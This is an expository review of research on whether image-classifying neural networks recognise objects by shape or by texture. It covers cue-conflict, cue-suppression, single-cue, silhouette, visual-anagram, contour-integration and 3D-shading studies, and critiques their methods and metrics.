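The team ran several controls. People told to ignore the shape and click the texture's class still showed a substantial shape bias. Networks that were much deeper, wider or smaller also leaned towards texture, as did one trained on a different collection of photographs. The team also replaced style transfer with a simpler method, filling an object's silhouette with another class's texture on a white background. People still followed shape, but the networks' texture bias was less pronounced.

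Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks tend to classify by local texture instead of global shape. They attributed this bias to the ImageNet photographs and did not think the architecture made it inevitable, because the same ResNet-50 design scored 81% for shape after training on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings.

### Objections to the images

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the way this experiment presents its cues. One is that the texture pictures contain more than texture. The Gram matrix discards the positions of patterns, but it keeps colour and the patterns themselves, which can include a chair leg or the rim of a dial. A network that classifies an airplane covered in clock texture as a clock may have recognised part of a clock.

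Kim and colleagues found evidence for such leakage by comparing networks' accuracy, class by class, on the stylised cues and on pictures containing only shape. Accuracy on the supposed shape cue correlated with accuracy on edge drawings, but hardly with accuracy on silhouettes. Accuracy on the supposed texture cue also correlated with accuracy on shape. Some of the "texture" choices in the table may therefore be choices of local shape over global shape. Geirhos and colleagues had noted that a texture, as they defined it, can contain local shapes.

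Burgert and colleagues also object that the texture fills the background. A convolutional network combines evidence from the whole image, so a texture that covers all of it has an advantage over an object that occupies the middle. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) tested this by covering the background of the cue-conflict images with an increasingly opaque white mask. The shape bias of every model rose steadily. With a fully white background, the vision transformers tested scored between 70 and 80%, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels with a method called DINO scored nearly 100%.

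*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect across 86 models. Masking the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did. A white background removes texture, but it also makes the object's outline easier to see, so the experiments do not show which matters more. Changing only the test images can move a network from one side of 50% to the other.

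The last of the three objections is that the response icons may have biased the human participants toward shape. The icons were silhouettes, so an unsure participant could have matched the outline in the image to an outline on the screen. The control in which participants tried to report texture does not rule this out, because it used the same icons.

People may also have chosen shape because they could not tell what the texture was. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time, and agreed poorly with one another about the textures. If people recognised each cue independently at those rates, named whichever one they recognised, and chose at random when they recognised both, their shape bias would be roughly 71% even with no preference for shape. The people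 in the original experiment scored 96%, so unrecognisable textures can explain a good part of their score, but probably not all of it.

### What the ratio leaves out

Kim and colleagues also criticise the formula for ignoring how often a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names them in 80% and 20%, although the second names one of the cues ten times as often. Geirhos and colleagues plotted how often each observer chose either correct class, but later studies that quote only the ratio omit this information.

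A rising ratio can therefore mean that a network has become worse at recognising texture. *Adversarial training*, which trains a network on images altered slightly to mislead it, appears to have this effect. Kim and colleagues tested ResNet-50s trained on alterations of various sizes. The network trained on the largest alterations had a shape bias of 74%, compared with 22% for the ordinary network. But it was worse at recognising both shape and texture when they tested each separately, by a method described below. Storing a network's weights at lower precision also raised shape bias while reducing recognition of both cues.

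Their last objection is that the benchmark ignores a network's answers outside a small set of classes. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third for an image, but only cats and dogs are allowed, the benchmark records "cat". In Kim and colleagues' tests, convolutional networks that could use all their ImageNet labels named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. Restricting the labels raised these figures to 20% and 30%.

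The restriction made little difference to the standard ResNet-50, whose shape bias was just under 20% with the full set of labels and 22% with the restricted set. It lowered the adversarially trained network's shape bias from 90% to 74%. One argument for the restriction is that the people in the experiment could choose only among 16 icons, and a network that must choose among 1,000 labels has a harder task.

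### Suppressing one cue at a time

These objections leave open how much a network needs each cue when an ordinary photograph contains both. A cue might win a conflict simply because it is more conspicuous. Burgert and colleagues therefore measured reliance, using this score:

relative accuracy = accuracy on altered images / accuracy on original images

The study used 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 everyday classes and altered them to suppress particular cues. Cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the squares was meant to suppress global shape, and doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid was meant to suppress what the study calls local shape. Converting the image to greyscale removed colour.

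For texture they used a *bilateral filter*, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A neighbour at distance d, whose colour differs by c, gets the weight

exp(−d²/2σₛ²) · exp(−c²/2σ꜀²)

where σₛ and σ꜀ set how quickly the weight falls with distance and with colour difference. Pixels on the far side of a strong edge differ in colour and count for less, so the filter smooths away fine detail and keeps much of the contour.

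Twenty people took part, each seeing only one version of any photograph. The timing was the same as in the cue-conflict experiment, but participants chose from an alphabetical list of class names rather than from icons, and could also answer "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right class a probability above 0.5.

The table gives relative accuracy for people and three networks. The standard and modern ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but the modern one trained for much longer, on images that were cropped, mixed together and partly erased. CLIP is a vision-language model that learned to match images to captions.

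| Suppressed cue | People | Standard ResNet-50 | Modern ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape (3 × 3 shuffle) | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| Local shape (6 × 6 shuffle) | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% | 75.8% |
| Texture (bilateral filter) | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% | 94.9% |
| Colour (greyscale) | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% |

On the unaltered photographs, all four were between 93 and 97% correct, so these differences barely showed in ordinary accuracy. The 6 × 6 shuffle reduced accuracy the most for all four. The standard ResNet-50 lost over 70% of its accuracy under the shuffle, but about 20% when texture was filtered out. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture, and that the cue-conflict results may have reflected a reliance on local shape.

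They also found that better training can reduce this reliance, since the modern ResNet-50 kept more than twice as much of its accuracy as the standard one. But EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two compact convolutional networks with up-to-date training, kept less than a quarter of their accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle. A plain vision transformer kept 64%, about the same as the modern ResNet-50, which counts against the idea that transformers are inherently more shape-based.

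In tests that suppressed two of three cues (shape, texture and colour), networks trained on everyday photographs were most accurate when only shape remained. They were less accurate with only texture, and their accuracy was almost zero with only colour.

### Medical and satellite images

Suppression, unlike cue conflict, works on images without recognisable object outlines, so Burgert and colleagues could also apply it to medical and satellite images. They trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five collections of each. To compare collections with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 was chance level and 1 was accuracy on the original images.

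Most of the medical networks lost a lot of accuracy in greyscale. This makes sense for skin lesions and stained tissue, where colour helps with diagnosis. The chest X-rays were already grey. Filtering out texture reduced accuracy moderately on images of tissue and blood cells, and only a little on images of retinas and skin. Shuffling generally reduced accuracy less than it did for everyday photographs.

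Texture mattered much more on the satellite images. Filtering it out substantially reduced performance in all five collections, and removing colour also reduced it noticeably. Farmland and residential areas have characteristic surface patterns but no standard outline, so texture is a sensible cue for them.

Starting from weights learned on ImageNet changed these results somewhat. The satellite networks then lost up to 20% less when texture or colour was missing, and up to 7% more when the image was shuffled. Since all these networks share one architecture, the differences must come from the images and the training. Burgert and colleagues thus agree with Geirhos and colleagues, who had also blamed the training data. By using the word "inherently" in their claim, Burgert and colleagues reject a view that Geirhos and colleagues had already rejected.

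### Does the suppression test clear networks of texture bias?

The conclusion depends on counting the whole loss from the 6 × 6 shuffle as reliance on shape, but the shuffle also removes medium-scale texture. In an image 224 pixels wide, each square is about 37 pixels across. Hair and fine scales fit inside a square and stay intact, but a coarser pattern, such as the patches on a giraffe or a wall of clocks, may repeat only every 50 pixels, so the cuts break it up. The bilateral filter averages over a neighbourhood only 12 pixels wide, so it leaves much of the coarser texture in place.

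Burgert and colleagues checked their alterations with two measures of texture, and the shuffled images scored perfectly on both. However, these measures could hardly have detected damage to larger patterns, because moving squares around barely changes either of them. One averages the variation in brightness within windows 11 pixels wide, and the other measures the energy in fine detail that repeats roughly every 20 pixels or less.

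Some textures clearly survive the shuffle. When the team examined all 1,000 ImageNet classes separately, the shuffle did unusually little harm to some, including zebra, spider's web, stone wall and corn. But for 88% of the classes, it did more harm than the texture filter.

Shuffling also adds a grid of artificial edges to the image. To see how much these matter, the team copied the seams from shuffled images onto unshuffled ones. With an 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and real shuffling reduced it to 7%. For the modern ResNet-50, the figures were 55% and 34%, so the seams accounted for more than half of its loss. The copied seams also interrupt some contours, so their effect isn't due only to the added edges. Still, the grid probably accounts for part of the apparent reliance on local shape.

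The BagNets described earlier classify ImageNet photographs well from separate patches 33 pixels wide, so 37-pixel squares should contain enough evidence for many correct answers. If the standard ResNet-50 cannot use that evidence after the squares are shuffled, either it depends on larger structures or the seams between the squares disturb it. Dependence on larger structures would support Burgert and colleagues against the strongest version of the texture hypothesis, in which a network only collects small patches of surface.

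#### Choosing images by a network's confidence

The way the team chose its photographs could also affect the result. They took the images that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and added some by hand in classes that had too few. Such images probably contain several strong cues at once, so a network can lose one and still answer correctly. This would make reliance on each cue look smaller than it is on a typical photograph. It also favours the ResNet-50 on the unaltered images. (Geirhos and colleagues had a similar filter, since they used only sources that all four networks recognised.)

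The analysis of all 1,000 classes gives some idea of the size of this effect. Average relative accuracy was 24% under the 6 × 6 shuffle and 62% under the texture filter. The shuffle again reduced accuracy more than the filter did, so the choice of images did not create that result. But filtering texture reduced accuracy by 38%, nearly twice the loss on the chosen photographs. The finer classes may explain some of the difference, because telling two breeds of dog apart requires more surface detail than telling a dog from a boat.

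#### The gap between networks and people

The standard ResNet-50 differs greatly from people on every row of the table, regardless of what the shuffle removes. With the texture filter, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the network lost 20%. The network also lost slightly more from the filter than from the 3 × 3 shuffle, whereas people lost slightly less. This fits the original claim that such networks depend on texture more than on global shape, although texture comes second when local shape is included in the comparison.

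The scoring rule exaggerates the gap a little, since a network that gave the right class a probability of 0.4 got no credit even if every other class scored far lower. When Burgert and colleagues took each network's top answer instead, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle, up from 28%. ConvNeXtV2, the best of the modern convolutional networks with reported results for this comparison, rose from 65% to 75%, almost level with people. The large gap therefore comes from the older kind of training, not from convolutional networks in general.

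Even so, a network can match people's relative accuracy without using their criterion. Burgert and colleagues point out that pretrained networks may have been trained on images similar to those in the test, because training programs often erase or cut out parts of images. They also acknowledge that shape, texture and colour depend on one another, so no filter removes one completely or leaves the others untouched. They add that the human experiment, with its brief exposures and 16 options, may not reflect how people see in everyday life.

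#### Matching the damage

The alterations also differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the bilateral filter left about half of the fine texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure. If a network loses more accuracy under the shuffle than under the filter, it could be because the network relies more on shape or just because the shuffle is the harsher treatment.

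Ning Jiang and colleagues tried to correct for this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features, without using any of the networks under test, and measured how well the 16 classes separated. Their measure of separability, J, is the scatter of the class averages divided by the scatter of images around their own class average. The damage done by an alteration is then

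SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If an alteration reduces J from 4 to 1, its SDI is 0.75. Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of a Gaussian blur, to suppress texture, and of a smooth warping of the image, to suppress shape. They then compared the two at equal SDI.

All five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from the blur than from the other alteration. Under these conditions, the networks relied more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' ranking. Vision transformers were generally more robust than convolutional networks to both alterations.

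This is good evidence that the ranking depends on how one balances the alterations, but it does not establish that texture comes first. Blurring removes fine contours as well as texture, and it lowered one measure of edge structure to 57% of its original value. Warping bends contours but does not cut them, so much of the local shape may survive. Jiang and colleagues also fitted their measure of separability to the same 800 photographs on which they calculated it, which probably makes the original classes look better separated than they are. They limit their conclusions to the alterations, networks, images and features they used.

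Kim and colleagues argue that the suppression test does not fully account for low-level texture and still depends on ratios. The criticism of ratios is weaker here than it was for cue conflict, because relative accuracy compares a network with itself, and Burgert and colleagues report the accuracy it started from, so readers can see if a network performs poorly overall.

Kim and colleagues also turned the suppression results into a preference score and applied it to networks whose training should have made them more shape-based. Two kinds of training did not significantly change the score, and training designed to promote shape shifted it towards texture. This counts against the test only if the training had the intended effect.

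The phrase "not biased towards texture" is therefore too broad. The suppression results do not show that standard networks use texture as little as people do, and which cue the networks rely on more, shape or texture, depends on the method of suppression. They are evidence that these networks need spatial structure larger than a small patch of surface, and that their reliance on each cue varies with training.

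### Testing each cue alone

Kim and colleagues propose an alternative, *REFINED-BIAS*, in which each test image contains only one cue. They chose ten groups of ImageNet classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. They collected 300 photographs for each group.

A shape image is made by isolating the object, blurring its interior and drawing the remaining contours as white lines on black. A texture image is made by cutting patches of four sizes from inside the object, avoiding its boundary, and rearranging them. People found these pictures much easier to recognise than the cue-conflict images. In a study, 66 participants recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

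The score uses all of a network's labels. For each image, the program ranks the labels by how strongly the network favours them and finds the position r of the correct one. *Sensitivity* is the average of 1/r:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

A correct label scores 1 if it is ranked first, 0.5 if second, and 0.01 if hundredth. Sensitivity is the average score, so for three images with those ranks it would be about 0.50. Ordinary accuracy would count second and hundredth place as equally wrong. Kim and colleagues calculate shape and texture sensitivity separately, and can then divide shape sensitivity by the sum of the two to get a preference.

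BagNets provide a useful check because they use only small image patches and so should have trouble with outlines. A BagNet with patches 9 pixels wide had a shape sensitivity of 0.05 and a texture sensitivity of 0.72. With patches 33 pixels wide, these rose to 0.24 and 0.80. Among convolutional networks in general, those that combine information over a larger area tended to be more sensitive to shape and less to texture.

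The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so it shows almost no preference on this benchmark, whereas it shows a strong preference for texture in cue-conflict tests. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the network does not depend strongly on texture. They also compared 32 ResNet-50s with different training and found that those more accurate on ImageNet tended to be more sensitive to both cues. Cue-conflict results had been contradictory, with higher accuracy linked to a preference for texture among networks with the same architecture but different training, and to a preference for shape among different architectures.

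The ResNet-50's near-equal scores are hard to interpret, however. Its shape score comes from hourglasses and clocks and its texture score from strawberries and coral, so the balance between them depends on how difficult the pictures are. Comparing two networks on the same pictures is safer than comparing two cues within one network. White lines on a black background also raise the same problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to give up edge drawings. A network may use contours well in photographs and still fail to recognise a drawing. Kim and colleagues reply that networks do much better on these images than on cue-conflict images. Convolutional networks chose the correct label from all the ImageNet labels for 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

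When the team tried classes with less distinctive shapes or textures, the expected effects of shape-focused training were no longer statistically significant. REFINED-BIAS therefore shows what a network can do with clear examples of each cue, and its results may not apply to a class like "dog", where neither cue is decisive. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that line drawings leave out some of an object's three-dimensional form, and that traces of shape may remain in the texture images.

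### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

Cue-conflict tests measure which cue a network prefers when cues disagree, suppression tests measure how much it relies on a cue, and REFINED-BIAS measures its sensitivity to one cue alone. A network could be highly sensitive to shape but rely on it very little if texture is always available as a substitute. It could also prefer texture in a conflict but lose almost no accuracy when texture is removed, if it can then use shape instead.

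Differently trained versions of ResNet-50 show how far the measures can diverge. Burgert and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both tested standard versions and versions trained with the same published modern recipe for 600 passes through the data, but they did not always use the same copies. The adversarially trained network is the one exposed to the largest alterations.

| Measure | Standard | Modern recipe | Adversarially trained |
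|---|---|---|---|
| Preference: shape bias under cue conflict | 22% | 21% | 74% |
| Reliance: accuracy kept after 6 × 6 shuffle | 28% | 62% | not tested |
| Reliance: accuracy kept after texture filter | 80% | 87% | not tested |
| Sensitivity to shape | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Sensitivity to texture | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The measures other than cue conflict suggest that the modern recipe made the network much better at recognising shapes and much less fragile, while adversarial training made it worse at recognising both shape and texture. On cue conflict alone, the modern recipe appeared to change nothing and adversarial training appeared to make the network far more like a person.

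Some researchers now word their claims accordingly. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), networks learned to imitate an edge-based model, and their choices on cue-conflict images moved close to people's. The paper describes this as a shift of preference towards shape, not as a reduction in the networks' reliance on texture.

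## Testing whether networks use the arrangement of parts

A classifier could choose shape over texture on every cue-conflict image without using an object's overall form. Suppose a network adds up evidence from short pieces of contour and ignores where they lie. In the picture of a cat with elephant skin, the pointed ears and the curve of a paw are evidence for "cat". If they outweigh the skin, the network outputs "cat", which counts as a shape choice. It would give the same output if the ears were attached to the paws. This network could have a shape bias of 100% and still be unable to tell Biederman's cup from his pail, which differ only in where the arc joins the cylinder.

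A test of global shape has to change the arrangement of parts while keeping the local contours, or change the contours while keeping the arrangement. Cutting a photograph into squares and shuffling them changes the arrangement, but it also breaks up coarse texture and adds a grid of seams. Several researchers have therefore used silhouettes, which have no texture, or made pictures for the purpose.

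### Glass animals and saw-toothed edges

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments on VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Some were also run on the older AlexNet. In one experiment, the researchers filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19's top answer matched the shape in five pictures, the texture in four, and neither in the other 31. On average, the correct shape ranked 209th among the 1,000 labels. The usual formula for shape bias counts only answers that match the shape or the texture, so it would give this network a score of 5/9, or 56%, although the network named the shape in only an eighth of the pictures.

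The network did better with manufactured objects than with animals, giving the shape's label a higher probability than the texture's for 14 of 20 objects but only 3 of 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that this may be because texture is a poor guide to objects such as sofas, which come in many fabrics, and because an animal's outline changes with its pose. They suggest the network may also rely on small contour features. These would help it recognize a hammer by its claw, but they are much the same from one four-legged animal to another.

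The team then tested the networks on photographs of 20 glass figurines, which people recognise easily. Neither network's top answer was right for any of them. VGG-19 answered "web site" for a goose and "can opener" for a polar bear. It had the right label among its top five for a shark and a grand piano, but it failed on five more glass pianos. Outline drawings were no easier, with no correct top answers in 40. "Envelope" was among VGG-19's top five for 19 of the drawings, probably because an envelope is also white with thin dark lines.

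VGG-19 did better with solid black silhouettes, ranking the correct label in its top five for 20 of 40. But that number fell to seven for white silhouettes on black and nine for red ones on white, and a red cannon brought "fire engine" into the top five. Changing the colour doesn't change the shape, so a criterion based only on shape would have given the same answers each time.

Despite these results, the networks may have had information about global shape but given it too little weight, which Baker and colleagues call the *latency problem*. They may also have made errors because glass has a misleading surface and outline drawings look unlike the training photographs. The errors on silhouettes suggested a more specific explanation. For a bear drawn mostly with straight edges, VGG-19's answers included "warplane" and "studio couch", which also have straight edges but look nothing like a bear.

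To test whether VGG-19 was using local contours, the team took six silhouettes whose correct labels were among its top five answers and altered each in two ways. One version rearranged the parts but kept most of the contour pieces. The other kept the overall shape but had a saw-toothed edge. Ten people saw each rearranged version for one second and wrote down what it showed, and ten others did the same with the saw-toothed versions.

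| Silhouettes | People correct | VGG-19: correct label in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97% | 6 of 6 |
| Parts rearranged | 28% | 5 of 6 |
| Saw-toothed edge | 92% | 0 of 6 |

The human score on unaltered silhouettes comes from 24 other objects. The network misidentified only one rearranged silhouette, a shirt, which it labeled "sweatshirt".

The reversal is striking, but the test used only six objects, which the team chose from those the network could already recognise. People could also describe what was wrong with the rearranged objects, while VGG-19 could only choose a label. All of them remarked that the objects were not real examples of their categories, and one wrote of seeing pieces of a broken guitar where the parts came from a violin. The saw teeth removed the original edge but also added a new cue, because they looked like curly fur and the network often answered with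 dog breeds such as poodles. The network may have made some use of the outline that this cue overrode.

Baker and colleagues' results support the claim that VGG-19 could recognise these objects without the normal arrangement of parts, and that the arrangement was not enough to correct its answer when the edges were misleading. This is narrower than their conclusion that such networks do not appear to represent global shape at all. The correct label's probability was also on average 2.26 times higher before the parts were rearranged, so either the network made some use of the arrangement or moving the parts damaged some local contours.

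### Networks that judge shapes as people do

Two years earlier, Kubilius and colleagues had judged convolutional networks much more favourably. Networks scored well above chance on silhouettes in the naming test. The researchers also compared which shapes networks and people treat as similar.

One test used nine invented shapes, each tall, square or wide and also spiky, smooth or built from cube-like parts. People mostly grouped them by whether they were spiky, smooth or cube-like, so a tall spiky shape went with a wide spiky one. Comparing the shapes' pixels grouped them by proportions instead. The upper layers of three convolutional networks grouped the shapes much as people did, while simpler vision programs mostly grouped them as the pixel comparison did. In another test, people rated the similarity of 36 unrecognisable letters, six from each of six invented fonts. The networks accounted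 for the ratings as fully as the disagreement among raters allowed.

Kubilius and colleagues also report that the networks were sensitive to *non-accidental properties*. These are features that stay the same across most changes of viewpoint, such as whether an edge is straight or curved, and Biederman's theory describes objects in terms of them.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Baker and colleagues repeated the silhouette test and got a broadly similar result: VGG-19's top answer was correct for 12 of 40 silhouettes (30%), against about 40% in the earlier work. The similarity tests don't show whether networks use the arrangement of parts, because an observer can tell that a shape is spiky from any short stretch of its edge. People paid less attention to the shape's proportions, which are a more global property. A network that ignored the arrangement of parts could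 therefore have matched people on the nine shapes. Letters in the same font likewise share a style of stroke. These experiments are good evidence that networks and people respond to similar features of contour, but the two may still use those features differently to name a whole object.

### Frankenstein silhouettes

In 2022 Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested arrangement more systematically, using animal silhouettes they called "Frankensteins". They cut each silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves, so that a bear in profile had its head above its hind legs. This preserves nearly all of the contour, so it should impair recognition for an observer who relies on the arrangement of parts but have little effect on one who relies on local features.

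People did worse on the Frankensteins, while the convolutional networks did about as well as before. According to York University, Elder argued that this difference could be dangerous in real-world applications. Doshi and colleagues point out weaknesses in the method. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and a plain black figure can hide subtle differences in how the parts fit together.

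Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a much larger comparison in *iScience* in 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they tested people and more than 200 networks, with varied designs and training, on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes, and some showed a texture such as fur with no outline. Others filled the picture with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but removed the single large outline. None of the networks fully reproduced the human pattern across these conditions, and they consistently did worse than people on the silhouettes. According to Rhein-Zeitung's report under the same headline (2026), some networks mistook cats for crossword puzzles.

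This is hard to reconcile with Athreya and Malladi's finding that most of their models named silhouettes more accurately than people did, though they used different pictures and included large commercial systems. Accuracy on silhouettes is also an imperfect measure of whether a network uses global shape. VGG-19 still recognised five of the six silhouettes whose parts Baker and colleagues had rearranged, so a network can name silhouettes better than people do and still be using pieces of the edge. The pictures full of small copies are ambiguous too, because each copy has its own outline.

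### Object anagrams

Doshi and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity with anagram-like pictures. The same sixteen square patches, placed in a four-by-four grid, form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same fur-like strokes and bits of contour, so a classifier that uses only local evidence can barely tell them apart.

The pictures come from a *diffusion model*, a program that turns random noise into an image in many small steps, guided by a text description. At each step, the program estimates which noise to remove from the current image to make it look more like a wolf. It then rearranges the patches and makes a second estimate for an elephant. It puts the second estimate back into the original order, adds it to the first and uses the sum for the next step. The image gradually comes to look like a wolf in the original arrangement and an elephant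 in the other.

The benchmark has 72 such pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. The *Configural Shape Score* is the share of pairs in which a network names both animals correctly:

CSS = (1/N) Σ [first picture correct and second picture correct]

where N is the number of pairs and the bracket is 1 when both answers are right and 0 otherwise. A classifier that ignored the order of the patches would give both pictures the same label, so it could get one of them right and would score zero. Random guessing gives 1/81, or about 1.2%. The rule is strict. A network that names each picture correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, scores only 49%.

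The 86 models' scores covered almost the whole range from chance to near the human level. (The human participants saw each picture for 750 milliseconds and chose among nine icons.) The table gives some of the scores.

| Model | What it learned from | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | Images paired with text | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP (G/14) | Images paired with text | 77.8% |
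| DINOv2 (B/14) | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| Ordinary vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | Labelled photographs | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 16.7% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labelled photographs | 5.5% |

The best models were all vision transformers trained using text or unlabelled images. But the transformer design alone was not enough for a high score. SigLIP and the ordinary transformer in the table have the same basic design and almost the same ImageNet accuracy (75.0% and 76.4%), yet SigLIP identified both animals in more than three times as many pairs.

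BagNets served as a control for local cues. When patches move, new patterns appear where their edges meet, and a network might recognise the animal from those patterns alone. The networks also received only the central 224 by 224 pixels of each 256-pixel picture, so the outer patches lost a strip that depended on their position. A BagNet could use either of these local differences, but the three that Doshi and colleagues tested scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the differences evidently help very little. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, which is low but well above what local evidence seems to allow. This counts against the view that standard convolutional networks cannot use the arrangement of parts.

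#### Why shape bias does not predict the score

Across the 86 models, shape bias and the Configural Shape Score had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. The connection was even weaker when researchers tried to raise shape bias. Training on stylised images, adversarial training, and keeping only the most active units in each layer all raised shape bias a great deal but had little or no effect on performance on the anagrams.

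Once such methods have weakened the influence of texture, a network may classify most of the cue-conflict images by their local contours, even if it has learned nothing new about how parts fit together. The two pictures in an anagram have the same texture and differ only in arrangement, so a network cannot tell them apart just by relying less on texture.

The anagram score also predicted other behaviour better than shape bias did. Its correlation with accuracy on noisy images was 0.81, against 0.62 for shape bias, and its correlation with reliance on the object over its background was 0.76, against 0.32. These correlations don't show that sensitivity to arrangement causes the other strengths, since the high-scoring models also tend to have had more training data and different training goals.

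The pictures limit what the score can show. All nine categories are animals, and Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion model may produce only some of the possible arrangements of parts. The text descriptions specified paintings in black on a grey background. Captioned images from the web probably include many more paintings than ImageNet does, so some of SigLIP's advantage may come from familiarity with the style. That familiarity could exaggerate the gap between kinds of training, but it would not explain the gap between networks and people on photographs.

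### Joining fragments into a contour

To use an outline, an observer first has to group its pieces. People can do this even when most of a drawing is missing, an ability known as *contour integration*. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues tested this ability in 50 people and 1,038 networks, about half of which they had trained.

The team extracted the contours of 48 everyday objects from 12 categories and replaced them with separate dots or with short line segments that pointed along the contour. The fullest version had as many fragments as would fit without overlapping, and the sparsest had 12% of that. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. For all 1,038 networks, the team trained a simple linear readout on the network's internal activity,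 using 120 other fragmented pictures at each level, which gave the networks some practice with the task. For the 621 networks that give ImageNet labels, the team also used those labels directly as answers.

Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of fragments. If x is the percentage of fragments present, the fitted curves, for people and for the publicly available networks, are

people: 0.29 ln x − 0.51

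networks answering directly: 0.04 ln x − 0.03

networks with a trained readout: 0.09 ln x + 0.03

With all the fragments present (x = 100), these give 83% for people, 15% for networks answering directly and 44% for networks with a readout. With 12% of the fragments present, people drop to about 21% and networks with a readout to 25%, so people gain more from each additional fragment. Most of the networks did as well as people on the unbroken contours and the colour photographs, so their difficulty was with the gaps between fragments.

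Accuracy varied widely between networks. The best predictor of a network's accuracy was the size of its training set, with a correlation of 0.81, and the largest sets had over five billion images. The type of architecture mattered relatively little. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, was nearly as accurate as people without any added readout, and far more accurate than any other model that answered directly.

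Lonnqvist and colleagues compared performance on segments and dots to examine how observers solved the task. Unlike dots, segments show which way the contour runs, so an observer who links fragments should do better with them. Both people and networks did, though the networks benefited less on average. The benefit was larger in networks trained on more data (a correlation of 0.59), and those networks also did better overall. The team concluded that large amounts of data may be enough for a network to learn contour integration, without special wiring like that in the visual cortex. Another possible explanation is that the largest collections contain more drawings and logos.

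Small ResNets trained on both fragmented pictures and photographs had a higher shape bias than the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on stylised images, though their accuracy on colour photographs was slightly lower. The ResNet-50 had barely half of people's advantage for segments, so training it to prefer shape had not given it a human ability to join contours. Doshi (2025) also found that standard convolutional networks lack human-like contour integration after ordinary training but can acquire it through further training.

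Joining the segments of a contour is only part of using the arrangement of parts. A network might restore the curve of a pan's handle from a few segments but classify the image without using where the handle meets the pan.

GPT-4o's result also concerns familiar objects, which a model can name from a few distinctive parts. Comparing unfamiliar shapes that have no name requires some description of their form. University of Auckland researchers gave clinical vision tests to three commercial vision-language models, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Senior author Katherine Storrs said the models were "excellent at recognising objects" but bad at comparing unfamiliar shapes or the lengths of lines (University of Auckland, *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*, 2026). The models may, however, extract the necessary information from the image and fail to turn it into a correct answer in words.

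### Shape in three dimensions

Silhouettes leave out shading and the shadows that one part of an object casts on another, both of which help people judge depth. If networks depend on these cues to recognise a shape, tests with flat figures would make them look less sensitive to shape than they are. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, using computer models of 100 objects in ten categories, such as elephants, mugs and telephones. The team included Nicholas Baker, who led the 2018 study.

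The test images showed each object from 12 directions, with each view repeated in 100 different textures. This gave 120,000 images with shading and 120,000 matching ones with only the outline. The five networks tested were an ordinary ResNet-50, two more trained on stylised or blurred images, and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin. More than 120 people also took part, naming the shape in one block of trials and the texture in another.

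With the outline alone, the networks named the shape in 35% of pictures on average and the texture in 27%. Adding shading raised shape answers to 46% and lowered texture answers to 19%, so the average shape bias rose from 56% to 70%. People named the shape in 87% of the outline pictures and 92% of the shaded ones. People were told to report the shape and the networks were not, but this cannot explain the whole gap. Even if every texture answer had counted as a correct shape answer, the networks would have been right only about 61% of the time.

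Four of the five networks chose shape more often than texture even without shading. Cutler and colleagues accept that this challenges the view, supported by Baker's earlier study, that modern networks recognise objects mainly by texture. Training on stylised or blurred images made little difference here, lowering ResNet-50's texture choices with outlines from 44% of the total to 42% and 41% respectively.

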